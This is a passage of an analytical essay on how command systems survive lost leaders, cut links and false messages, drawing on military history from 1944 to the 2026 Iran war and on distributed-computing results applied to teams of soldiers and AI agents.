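At one o'clock the division might decide to pull back over the river. The battalions at the railway bridge would not know, and would fight until midnight to protect a crossing that was no longer taking place. A good statement of intent outlasts the plan, but it still depends on what the commander knew when writing it. The commander can limit the damage by giving the statement an end time, such as midnight in this example.

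Sensible local choices can also conflict. If the engineers had reached the broken bridge first, they might have put up their portable bridge, reasoning that the brigade wanted to cross. That would have reopened the road for the enemy. Israel had a similar problem in the Sinai in 1956. General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders their objectives and great freedom in reaching them, but they failed to coordinate their movements. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted the lack of stronger control.

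A unit that has learned to carry on without orders is hard to stop. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to wage guerrilla war and never to surrender or kill himself. Japan surrendered the following August. Onoda saw leaflets announcing the surrender within months, and aircraft later dropped letters and photographs from his family, but he took them for enemy tricks. He and his companions killed about 30 people on the island. He stopped in March 1974, after his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, flew to Lubang and read him an order to cease operations.

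Onoda kept pursuing an aim that everyone else had abandoned. Messages reached him, though he is usually cited as an example of a soldier out of contact. He had no way to tell a real order from a forged one, and the army had trained him to expect forgeries. A code word agreed in 1944 might have brought him home decades earlier, provided he believed the enemy had not obtained it.

### Nuclear weapons

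The danger of letting units act independently is clearest in nuclear command, because a missile cannot turn back after launch, while a battalion that misreads its orders usually can. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after an attack on the leadership, and must never go off otherwise. Many measures that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet.

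Predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance, helps ensure that a nuclear force can always respond to an attack. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. An enemy who killed the president could then still expect retaliation, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

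Some invented numbers show how the two risks move together. Suppose each person with launch authority has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack, and a one in a thousand chance each year of using the weapons wrongly. With n such people acting independently:

chance that at least one survives = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

chance of at least one wrongful use in a year = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With one person, the chance of retaliation is 50% and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. With ten, they rise to 99.9% and about 1%. Requiring two people to agree reduces the risk of wrongful use, but then two have to survive and be able to reach each other. The formulas assume that people make errors independently, but one false warning could mislead all ten.

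In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate with nuclear missiles even if its military leadership could not be reached. David Hoffman described the system in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. Duty officers in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with the military leadership and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the working system still relied on the officers to launch the rockets.

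Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who fears he has only minutes left to retaliate has a strong reason to fire on the first warning, while one who trusts the officers in the bunker to retaliate can wait to see whether the warning is false. The argument is serious, but Perimeter moves the danger to the bunker, where a few isolated officers could mistake a nuclear accident during a communications failure for the end of their government.

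The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 faced a similar uncertainty during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. They were out of contact with Moscow and had a nuclear torpedo aboard when American ships dropped practice depth charges to make them surface. Accounts differ, but according to one officer, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before others calmed him down.

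Iran's decentralised defence plan involves the same trade-off with conventional weapons, where a mistaken attack is less catastrophic but can still widen a war. How much independence to give units depends on whether failing to act or acting wrongly is the greater danger.

### The case for a single hierarchy

Anna Simons, an anthropologist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, is sceptical of mission command. In *21st-Century Challenges of Command* (2017), published by the U.S. Army War College, she argues that an army needs one clear hierarchy, headed by a commander who "owns" the war until it ends. The foreword sums up her view by calling hierarchy the most powerful antidote to paralysis people have invented.

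Simons drew on her observation of special operations commanders, mainly in Afghanistan. They spent much of their time negotiating with other American headquarters, allied contingents and civilian agencies, none of which could give the others orders. Commanders also rotated out before their plans had time to work. She retells a story about an Iraqi general who found new American commanders easy to handle because he could stall each one for a year and then begin again with the next. She also quotes George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, who told a meeting "We cannot manage by cooperation" when he pressed for one commander over all the forces in a theatre in December 1941.

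Simons argues that supporters of mission command rarely explain who is responsible for coordinating the units. General Martin Dempsey had written of networked operations in which any unit could support any other, and she asked who would orchestrate them. At the canal, two battalions could claim the same engineers, with nobody entitled to choose between them.

The paralysis she describes came from too many superiors, not from an enemy cutting them off from their troops, so her evidence bears only indirectly on a brigade that has just lost its headquarters. Much of her argument fits with command by intent, since subordinates can't serve one purpose if rival superiors give them several. But her argument conflicts with it over how much should depend on one person. A commander who runs a war for years would build up knowledge that no deputy fully shares, which would make that commander a more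 valuable target.

Hierarchy has one advantage when leaders die, because it settles who takes over. On 8 October 1918, German machine guns in the Argonne Forest killed an American platoon's lieutenant, and a sergeant took command. He sent a smaller group behind the German lines, where another burst killed six men and wounded three. The highest-ranking man still unhurt was a corporal, Alvin York, so he took charge of the remaining seven. By the U.S. Army's account, they came back with 132 prisoners. York could see who was left, but two battalion commanders with dead radios cannot tell whether their brigade's deputy commander is alive, even if both know that the deputy is next in command.

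## What mathematics says about lost leaders, cut links and false messages

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied groups in the position of those two battalion commanders, usually with failing machines in mind. They model a group as members that send each other messages, then prove what the group can and cannot do. The proofs apply to soldiers, servers and AI agents if the real group fits the assumptions.

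### Twenty agents without their hub

Suppose 20 agents can pass on one another's messages. In a star, one agent is the hub and the other 19 are linked only to it. In a ring, each agent is linked to two neighbours. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other.

| | Star | Ring | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 19 | 20 | 190 |
| Longest route between two agents | 2 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
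| After the most damaging single loss | 19 isolated agents | 19 agents in a line | 19 agents, all linked |
| After the most damaging pair of losses | 18 isolated agents | Two groups of nine | 18 agents, all linked |

An attacker who removes one of the star's 20 agents at random has a 1 in 20 chance of hitting the hub, but one who knows which agent is the hub can isolate all the others by removing it. That is why some botnet operators have switched from a central server to peer-to-peer links. The ring stays connected after any single loss, though a message may then need 18 steps to arrive. Losing two agents splits the ring in 170 of the 190 possible cases. In the complete network, the remaining agents stay connected whichever ones are lost, but a network of 1,000 agents would need almost half a million links.

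The table treats the agents as interchangeable apart from their links. If the only agent with the plan disappears from a complete network, the other 19 can still all communicate with each other, but none of them has the plan. The hub may also be a machine rather than a leader. In Anthropic's November team, the hub was the gateway to the shared database, whichever agent was in charge.

Large networks are rarely so tidy. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. They grew the other by adding nodes that tended to link to those that already had many links. The result was a "scale-free" network, in which a few hubs have a great many links and most nodes have only one or two.

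They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. The scale-free network withstood random removal very well. Losing 5% of its nodes this way did not lengthen the average route between the rest. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route, and removing about 18% in this order broke the network into small pieces. The homogeneous network broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes, and the order of removal made little difference. Removing the most connected nodes first broke up a 6,209-node map of the Internet at about 3% and a sample of 325,729 web pages at 6.7%.

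Decapitation is harder than these figures suggest. The scale-free model broke up only after losing its 1,800 best-connected nodes, and even 3% of the Internet map is about 186 nodes. To remove that many hubs, an attacker would need a large force and an accurate map of the network.

The Internet result also has a more basic problem. Each node on that map was an autonomous system, a whole network run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) says attacking such a node is unrealistic and may be impossible. The links stood for commercial relationships, so a path on the map might not be a route that data could take. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* adds that the map leaves out how the Internet's routing system detects and reacts to breaks.

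Removing the most connected nodes isn't always the best attack either because, as *NetBreaker* (2026) explains, the damage depends on which nodes are removed together. Suppose two groups of nine agents can communicate only through two relays. Every agent is linked to all the others in its group, and each relay has one link to each group. The relays have the fewest links, and removing one leaves the groups connected through the other, but removing both cuts the groups off from each other.

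Finding the smallest set of removals that breaks up a network to a given degree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is quick for every large network. This doesn't protect a small team, because a computer can try every subset of its members, which is roughly one million subsets for 20 agents. Attackers can use approximate methods on large networks. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), researchers don't agree on how to measure the damage or how small the fragments should be, so a method that is best by one measure may not be best by another.

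### Two generals who want to be certain

Jim Gray, a database researcher, posed the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn". B receives it, but A doesn't know that, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm receiving it.

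*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose five were enough. Whoever sent the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the fifth message is lost, so four messages would have been enough. The same argument removes the fourth message, then the third, until none are left, but without any messages general B would never have heard of the attack.

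The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of this knowledge, but a guaranteed joint attack requires every layer.

The generals fail to agree on a joint attack even when every messenger gets through, because one might not have. The result therefore holds before any enemy starts jamming. Armies manage joint attacks anyway because commanders accept a small risk. If each messenger has a one in ten chance of capture, A can send four and attack regardless. If B attacks on receiving any of them, the chance of A attacking alone is one in 10,000. If the enemy raises the chance of capture to nine in ten, that risk rises to about 66%. Cutting links does damage by raising this risk, which the theorem does not measure.

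The generals could also have agreed on a plan before they separated. *Common knowledge revisited* restates a stronger result from Halpern and Moses, that where messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would do so without any messages. Halpern and Moses mention two other ways to get common knowledge. People can belong to the same community, as when all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or they can all be present when something happens. If two battalion commanders hear their commander's intent in the same room, each sees the other hear it, which would not happen if they were briefed separately.

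This is a good formal argument for command by intent. AI collectives may also have an advantage here, since developers can give every copy of a model the same instructions before the copies start work. But each copy must also be able to trust that the others have those instructions, and an attacker who can slip in an impostor undermines that trust.

### When a network splits

A cut link can split a group into two parts that both still work. Suppose 20 agents each keep a copy of the team's task list, and a fault separates 12 of them from the other eight. If one of the eight then tries to claim a task, it cannot tell whether one of the 12 has already claimed it.

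The agent can wait until the network recovers, or go ahead and risk a conflict. Computer scientists call this a choice between consistency and availability. A system is consistent if every answer fits a single up-to-date record, and available if every request eventually gets an answer. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), prove that no system can guarantee both when communication may fail. Their proof essentially describes the agent's situation. The agent's own side of the network looks the same whatever the other side has recorded, so waiting doesn't help while the split lasts.

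A common compromise is to let a group act only if it contains more than half of the members. If 20 agents are split into groups of 12 and eight, the 12 can continue and the eight must stop. Google's Chubby service, which other programs use to coordinate, follows this rule and works as long as more than half of its servers are running. The rule is a good defence against accidents, but an attacker who can choose which links to cut will try to split the agents into two groups of ten, so that neither can act.

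If mistakes do little harm, both sides of a cut link can carry on and sort out the conflicts later. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of an airline that takes bookings from slightly old data. This is safe while most seats are free, but as the plane fills up, the airline needs accurate numbers to avoid overbooking. The harm from a one-hour cut can therefore depend on when it happens, even if the equipment and the attack are the same.

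A slow link causes similar trouble, because an agent can't tell whether a message is late or lost, or whether its sender has failed. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time and even one member might crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group will reach agreement. Practical systems get round this by assuming that delays will settle down for long enough to reach agreement. They can then survive the crash of fewer than half of their members, or up to nine out of 20.

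Most of these systems elect a temporary leader. A group can therefore be decentralised, in that any member may take charge, and still have a coordinator at any given moment. Killing that coordinator forces the group to hold another election. An attacker might do better by disrupting the links so often that no election finishes, though Gilbert and Lynch warn that flooding a network with hostile traffic is not simply the same as splitting it.

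### Members who lie

In a Byzantine fault, a member sends false or inconsistent messages instead of falling silent. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

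With one traitor among three generals, no procedure can guarantee that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and always act together. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who did receive "retreat" has to retreat. A lying commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants. With a third lieutenant, they can compare the orders they received and follow the majority, which works despite a single traitor.

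In general, withstanding *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 members, so 20 members can withstand six liars, but withstanding seven takes 22. The proof builds on the case of three generals. If 18 members could withstand six liars, three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of six members, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues showed that rough agreement, such as getting everyone to attack within ten minutes of one another, takes just as many loyal generals as exact agreement.

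The bound also assumes that messages between honest members arrive and that members can detect a missing message, which requires clocks and a limit on delays. Each broken link counts as one liar, so a group that can tolerate six liars can tolerate only four if two links are cut. With 20 members and six liars, the original procedure requires up to 254 million separate messages, though members can combine many of them.

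Digital signatures change this result if nobody can forge or alter a signed order, because the two lieutenants can then show each other what they received. If the commander signed two different orders, they know that the commander lied and can fall back on a rule such as "retreat". The honest members can then act alike however many liars there are. Voting on a decision is harder, because the honest members must still outnumber the liars. A summary of the earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gives 2*f* + 1 members as enough to withstand *f* liars when messages are signed, so 20 members could withstand nine. Part of Lieutenant Onoda's problem on Lubang was that he could not verify who had sent the messages he received.

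The harm a liar can do also depends on the shape of the network. In a star, a lying hub can tell every agent something different. Signatures stop it from altering the agents' messages to each other, but it can still refuse to pass them on. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for signed messages works on any network in which honest agents can reach one another through other honest agents. To withstand even one liar, their unsigned version needs each agent to have at least three neighbours, which rules out the ring, where each has only two.

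Agreement does not make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a sensor is faulty, their method guarantees only that everyone uses the same wrong reading. A signature proves who sent a report but not that the report is true, since an honest agent that an attacker has fooled will sign a false one. The limit of six liars is much less reassuring if the members are copies of one AI model, because a message that fools one copy may fool all 20 (a common-mode failure). Experiments are needed to show how AI agents cope with lying members in practice.

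### Acting alike without messages

Suppose all the links are down, but the 20 agents share a rule: "If the road bridge is gone, go to the railway bridge." They will act together only if they see the same situation. If each of them reads it correctly with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, then:

chance that all 20 read it correctly = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

average number who read it correctly = 20 × 0.95 = 19

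Whether this is good or bad depends on the task. If a single agent in the wrong place ruins the plan, the plan fails almost two times in three. If any 18 of the 20 agents are enough, it succeeds about 92% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each agent would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. In a team of 1,000 agents who are each right 99.9% of the time, there is only a 37% chance that nobody is wrong.

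Independence matters as much as accuracy. If all 20 agents rely on one camera that is right 95% of the time, they always act alike, but 5% of the time they all go to the wrong bridge, which is a worse result than one lost agent.

*Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, defines a team as a group whose members want the same thing but make different decisions using different information. The theory looks for the best rules to give members in advance, and for the value of letting one member see what another sees. The economist Theodore Groves noted that employees far down a large organisation may pursue their own aims. Team theory leaves this problem out, so it describes loyal soldiers or copies of one AI model better than a government split into factions. Even with a shared goal and working links, dividing the facts among members can make a group less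 successful. In *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model given all the facts.

A unit that has lost contact also has to decide how long to trust the last thing headquarters told it. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, extend Marschak and Radner's work to this question. In their simplest example, two independent sensors report signals that vary around zero, and an agent wants to estimate the current average. It can use one sensor's reading from now, or both readings from some time τ ago. If each signal has variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

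one fresh reading: σ²/4

two old readings: (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T))

*T* measures how slowly the signals change. After a time *T*, a reading retains about 14% of its value as a predictor. One current reading is more useful than a complete picture once the picture's age, τ, exceeds about 0.35*T*, or 21 minutes if *T* is an hour.

The old picture stays useful for longer when the members' decisions affect each other more. Moeller and Krishnamachari give a formula for a team that shares a resource and is penalized for its combined use. With 20 agents and the shared penalty weighted equally with each agent's own penalties, the crossover comes at about 0.32*T*. If the shared penalty weighs ten times as much, the crossover rises to about 1.17*T*, or 70 minutes in the same example. An isolated unit in a tightly coupled operation therefore has more reason to stick to the old plan than one with a task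 of its own. The model doesn't let a unit combine the old picture with what it sees, as a real unit can, so the numbers are best used as a guide to which should count for more when the two conflict.

### Repair, adaptation and easy tasks

The star's 19 isolated agents stay isolated only if they cannot open new links. If each carries a list of successors and their addresses, they can all connect to the next agent on the list, and the team is a star again within minutes. The agents then need a rule for how long to wait before giving up on the hub. If they wait only ten seconds, a brief fault may leave the team with two hubs giving different instructions. Waiting an hour avoids most of these mistakes, but the team loses that hour each time the hub has actually failed.

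A team can also rearrange its links to prepare for the next attack. *Novel Rewiring Mechanism for Restoration of the Fragmented Social Networks after Attacks* (2025) proposes moving links so that fewer routes pass through the busiest nodes, while keeping the overall distribution of links the same. In the removal experiments of Albert and colleagues, the network never responds, and the attacker never runs out of bombs or works from an old map. The model can err in either direction, and the percentages of nodes removed when a model network breaks up are a poor guide to how a live organisation would fare.

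The proofs about agreement do not rely in the same way on the group under attack staying passive. However it reorganises, a group of 20 that uses unsigned messages cannot guarantee agreement if seven of its members lie. But it can change what it needs to agree on. The generals could give up on a joint attack and each raid the enemy's supplies, as the scattered paratroopers in Sicily attacked whatever was nearest.

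Some work needs hardly any agreement. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of a service that returns the first 100 decimal places of π, which every server can do correctly without consulting the others. Much of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem came close to this. An agent that already had a statement to prove could have kept working on it after losing contact with the other agents, provided it could still reach the model and a copy of Lean, and its proof would still have been valid when the link came back. The team would have lost time to duplicated work, and would have lost more as the isolated agents ran out of statements they already knew were worth proving.

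## Campaigns against state command systems, from 1944 to the Iran war of 2026

On 8 June 1944, two days after the Allies landed in Normandy, British listening stations picked up a surge of radio traffic from Panzer Group West, a German headquarters whose job was to command the armoured divisions in northern France as a single reserve. The British used direction finding and decoded signals to locate it in a château at La Caine, about 12 miles south-west of Caen. The staff had parked their vehicles, including four large radio trucks, in the orchard but had done nothing else to hide them. On 9 June Field Marshal Erwin Rommel drove to the headquarters and ordered a counter-offensive against the Allied beachhead.

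Allied aircraft attacked the next evening. The staff left their dinner to watch the planes through binoculars and realised only at the last minute that they were the target. The first wave of fighter-bombers fired 136 rockets, and medium bombers dropped 552 bombs. The raid killed 18 staff officers, including the chief of staff, and wounded the commander, General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg. The bombs did little damage to the château but destroyed the communications equipment in the orchard.

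The raid did not hit the armoured divisions themselves, and the headquarters of the I SS Panzer Corps took command of those in the area. They could still defend their own ground, and on 11 June the 12th SS Panzer Division defeated a Canadian attack at Le Mesnil-Patry, where the Canadians lost 51 tanks and the Germans three. But nobody could organise a large attack by all the divisions together, because Panzer Group West had been the only German headquarters in the west able to handle so many mobile divisions. The Germans put off the counter-offensive for a day and then cancelled it. The surviving staff went back to Paris, and the headquarters did not return to action until 28 June.

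Of the four results an attack on command can have, this was a pause in coordination, and it lasted 18 days. It also made the German army perform worse when the Allies were weakest ashore. The army did not collapse, and Germany conceded nothing. Soviet planners later hoped radio-electronic combat would cause a similar delay that ground forces could use.

How much the raid contributed to the counter-offensive's failure is harder to measure than the length of the pause. The Allies were also using decoded signals to find and bomb fuel and ammunition dumps, so the divisions might have been too short of supplies to attack anyway. The Allies also could not repeat the success at will. They attacked the headquarters of the I SS Panzer Corps twice, with no effect.

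### Baghdad's telephones in 1991

In January 1991 a U.S.-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force its army out of Kuwait. The fullest account of the results is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The historian Eliot Cohen, a critic of Warden's style of analysis, directed the survey.

The planners kept one list of leadership targets, such as palaces, ministries and command bunkers, and another of communications targets, such as telephone exchanges and microwave relay stations. When Warden's staff drew up their plan in August 1990, the leadership list had five entries and the communications list had 19. By the end of the war they had 44 and 146. The coalition made nearly 850 strikes on these targets, 480 of them with precision-guided weapons. Each strike was one aircraft's attack on one aiming point.

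The planners narrowed their aims before the bombing started. A briefing in September 1990 listed a change of regime among the expected results. In October General Buster Glosson, who led the planning, briefed President George Bush and concluded that the president did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam Hussein. Saddam also moved constantly, so a campaign that depended on his death would probably have failed. The planners settled on disrupting his control of the country and the army.

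Baghdad could communicate with its forces in Kuwait through coaxial cables along the Tigris and Euphrates, parallel microwave relays, or fibre-optic lines along an oil pipeline. The first strikes targeted the exchanges where these routes met. At Al Karakh, probably the most important exchange in the country, planners aimed at the top two floors because they knew the switching equipment was there. Stealth bombers hit the building on the first and fifth days, destroying its microwave tower and a quarter of those floors.

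By the end of the second week, the planners could see that the national network was still working. It had more spare routes, and the Iraqis were better at restoring it, than they had expected. So the planners widened their targets, first to cable vaults under relay towers and then to two Baghdad bridges that they thought carried fibre-optic cables. Stealth bombers brought down spans of both bridges in February. The following week, intelligence officers suggested three more bridges, still hoping to cut Baghdad off from Kuwait. The list of communications targets had nearly trebled since the start of the war, partly because each round of strikes had left the Iraqis with some way to communicate.

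The planners had also hoped to force Iraqi officers off their landlines and onto the radio, where the coalition could listen to them. This did not happen before the ground offensive, because Iraqi commanders followed strict rules against using their radios. An army dug into fixed positions needs few orders, and the surviving parts of the network could carry them.

On 13 February 1991 two stealth bombers hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which American intelligence had reported as a possible command post. Families were spending the night on its upper level. Iraqi sources said that 200 to 300 civilians died, more than 100 of them children. Television pictures of the bunker slowed attacks on Iraq's leadership more than the country's air defences ever had. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, began reviewing every target in central Baghdad himself, and strikes on leadership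 targets dropped sharply until the last week of the war.

The researchers concluded that the Iraqi government's ability to function was "neither paralyzed nor broken" when the ground offensive began on 24 February. Military intelligence still counted about 45 leadership and communications targets as working. Saddam gave speeches on the radio throughout the war. Bob Simon, an American television reporter whom the Iraqis held prisoner for 40 days, overheard his guards listening to them. Iraq kept launching Scud missiles until 25 February, when Saddam apparently managed to send his forces in Kuwait a general order to withdraw.

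If the coalition had completely cut Saddam off from his army, the army could not have heard that order, which the coalition needed it to hear. The order is also evidence against the bombing alone having forced a political surrender, because Saddam gave it a day after the ground attack began, when his army was collapsing. Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south rebelled soon afterwards. This was the closest Saddam's state came to breaking up, but it followed a defeat on the battlefield as well as the bombing, and he still had enough troops to crush both revolts.

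No one knows how badly the strikes disrupted the government in the meantime. The U.S. Air Force survey notes that officials had to move, some of them died, and back-up power and links tend to be less reliable. Its researchers thought the harm must have been considerable but could not estimate it without Iraqi records. They also chose not to judge success by the most ambitious aims, killing Saddam and cutting his communications completely. By that measure the air campaign had failed entirely, which they found paradoxical in one of the most lopsided victories in modern history. But this is a paradox only if attacks on the leadership won the war, and more than half of the coalition's air attacks were against Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait.

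Admirers of Warden read the war differently. A HistoryNet review of his book *The Air Campaign* credits his ideas as the intellectual foundation of an air war that routed Saddam's forces in 42 days. It also reports his view that air power alone can win wars in "many circumstances", which it says the events of the 1990s came close to confirming. According to the foreword to Davis's *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*, the U.S. Air Force used the strikes on Iraq as the template for its later campaigns in Bosnia, Serbia and Afghanistan, where planners again stressed centres of gravity and leadership targets.

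Warden's supporters can reasonably answer the survey's verdict by pointing out that nobody carried out his theory in full. On the first night the coalition targeted only the more likely of Saddam's possible locations, usually with one precision weapon each. Strategic targets of all kinds, including power stations and weapons plants, received only about 15% of the strikes on ground targets. After Al Firdos, political caution gave the Iraqi leadership more than a week of relief, a pause that parallel attack is supposed to prevent. But any democracy that bombs a capital will probably face similar limits, and the strikes on communications did continue for weeks without isolating Baghdad.

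### Fifty attempts to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003

Twelve years later the United States openly tried to kill Saddam. At 3:15 a.m. on 20 March 2003, two stealth bombers opened the war by dropping four 2,000-pound bombs on Dora Farms, in south-eastern Baghdad, where a CIA informant had placed him. Up to 40 cruise missiles followed. The bombers were aiming at a bunker that did not exist, according to Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war on the ground in Iraq for its report *Off Target*. The strike killed one civilian and wounded 14. Saddam appeared in a television interview days later.

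American aircraft made 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion, and none killed its intended target. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch examined most closely killed 42 civilians. Inaccurate weapons were not the problem, since nearly two-thirds of the bombs that American and British aircraft dropped that year were precision-guided, compared with 8% in the 1991 war.

The planners often did not know where the leaders were. They tracked some of them through Thuraya satellite phones, which reported their own position to within about 100 metres. A caller could therefore have been anywhere in a circle with this area:

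π × 100² ≈ 31,400 square metres

On 7 April a bomber dropped four satellite-guided bombs on a house in the Mansur district, killing about 18 civilians. The Americans had reportedly intercepted a call suggesting that Saddam was there. Half the bombs of that type land within 13 metres of the aiming point, but the phone's position was known far less precisely, and someone else might have been holding the phone. Officers praised the speed of the strike, which came 45 minutes after the report, but it left little time to check who was in the house or next door.

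VOA quoted a Pentagon official, who had not yet read the report, as responding that attacks on leaders can shorten a war if they remove key commanders. That is possible, but none of the attacks in this war did. Human Rights Watch made an exception for strikes by armed drones, whose operators can see the target during the attack.

The count of 50 failures records only whether a leader died, but the strikes were meant to stop leaders from commanding. A general who expects a bomb every time he switches on his phone will use it less, move house every night and keep his staff small, which slows his orders even if every bomb misses. Human Rights Watch was investigating harm to civilians and did not try to measure this effect.

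Baghdad fell to American ground troops on 9 April with Saddam still free. By mid-November US forces had captured, killed or accepted the surrender of 40 of the 55 Iraqis on their most-wanted list, all after the declared end of major combat. Of the four results, this was the collapse of the organisation, and it happened because an army drove to the capital. Nobody restored Saddam's command system, and nobody with authority over the country signed a surrender, so the Americans had to put their policy into effect themselves through an occupation that lasted years.

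### Iran after 28 February 2026

In the first hour of their war on Iran, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel struck a meeting of senior officials in Tehran and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, as Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) recounts. American bombers had tried to kill leaders in Iraq 50 times and failed each time. The Irish Times (2026) reported that a strike on a meeting in the capital killed 30 key officials. Iranian state television said the dead included the chief of staff of the armed forces, the defence minister, the head of the defence council and Mohammad Pakpour, commander of the Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army with its own missiles, navy and businesses.

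Pape had thought it very hard to kill a wartime leader from the air. In Iran the attackers did it on the first day, so the war is a better test than Iraq of what happens after the leader is dead.

Iran kept firing as formal authority passed to a three-person interim leadership and then to Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom the same strike had injured. In March the attackers also killed Ali Larijani, the security chief. Ynet described him as the elder Khamenei's real successor and reported that the attackers found him in a safe house in Tehran. Iranian missile launches were increasing that week, although each barrage was fairly small. Israeli officials told Ynet that Iran's command system was shaken but not broken. After 18 days of war, *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?* (Farhadi, 2026) also found that the Guards were still active, with signs of strain inside the government.

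Parts of Iran's command recovered at different speeds. Missile fire continued with no long break, and a new supreme leader was in office within weeks. Filling the senior military posts took until August, when, according to Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Mojtaba Khamenei made six appointments in 48 hours. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran fills senior military posts left vacant after Israeli-US strikes* reports that one of them formally made Ahmad Vahidi chief of the Guards. Pakpour had been dead for more than five months by then. Someone must have been doing his job, so the date of an appointment is a poor guide to when command recovered.

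It is also uncertain who was in charge. Mojtaba Khamenei did not appear in public. In March Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told 1News (2026), "The Revolutionary Guard is the state now." Agence France-Presse (2026) reported in *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?* that by early June Khamenei had issued around a dozen written statements, and that the president and a senior general said they had met him. Farzan Sabet, an Iran specialist in Geneva, told the agency that Khamenei probably oversaw the general direction of policy with help from his office. In August Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, quoted Israeli officials who said Khamenei was still badly wounded, and former intelligence officers who thought the Guards might be making the key decisions.

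In June Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, but it fell short of a political surrender. Mojtaba Khamenei said that he had approved the memorandum only because the president and the negotiators had made him promises, and that Iran would not submit to American demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. He had reasons to sound defiant at home, but the bombing does not seem to have persuaded the leaders who emerged from the war. When Iran held the elder Khamenei's funeral in July, officials and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the new leadership was younger, more entrenched and more hard-line than the old one.

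The matter is still unsettled. On 7 December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had so far not permitted nuclear negotiations, according to Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026). Eslami also dismissed President Trump's threats to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected nuclear site. His statement is hard to reconcile with what Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in July. Araghchi said that a six-member committee led the nuclear talks and that he had never met Khamenei, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. Eslami may have meant only that the leader had not approved a new round. On the day Eslami spoke, Iran's navy said that an oil tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem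 Post's *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*.

The strikes weakened Iran's performance and left gaps in its high command, but they did not bring down the state. Nine months later, the United States was still pressing for nuclear talks. *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Schmitt, 2026) describes air power in this war as "both essential and insufficient".

### How much mosaic defence explains

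On the second day of the war, Araghchi attributed Iran's staying power to "Decentralised Mosaic Defence". The Guards began developing this plan in the mid-2000s, after watching American troops destroy Saddam's centralised state in Iraq. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, split up their command, according to The National (2026). State media described the aim as a large, dispersed militia that could wear down an invader.

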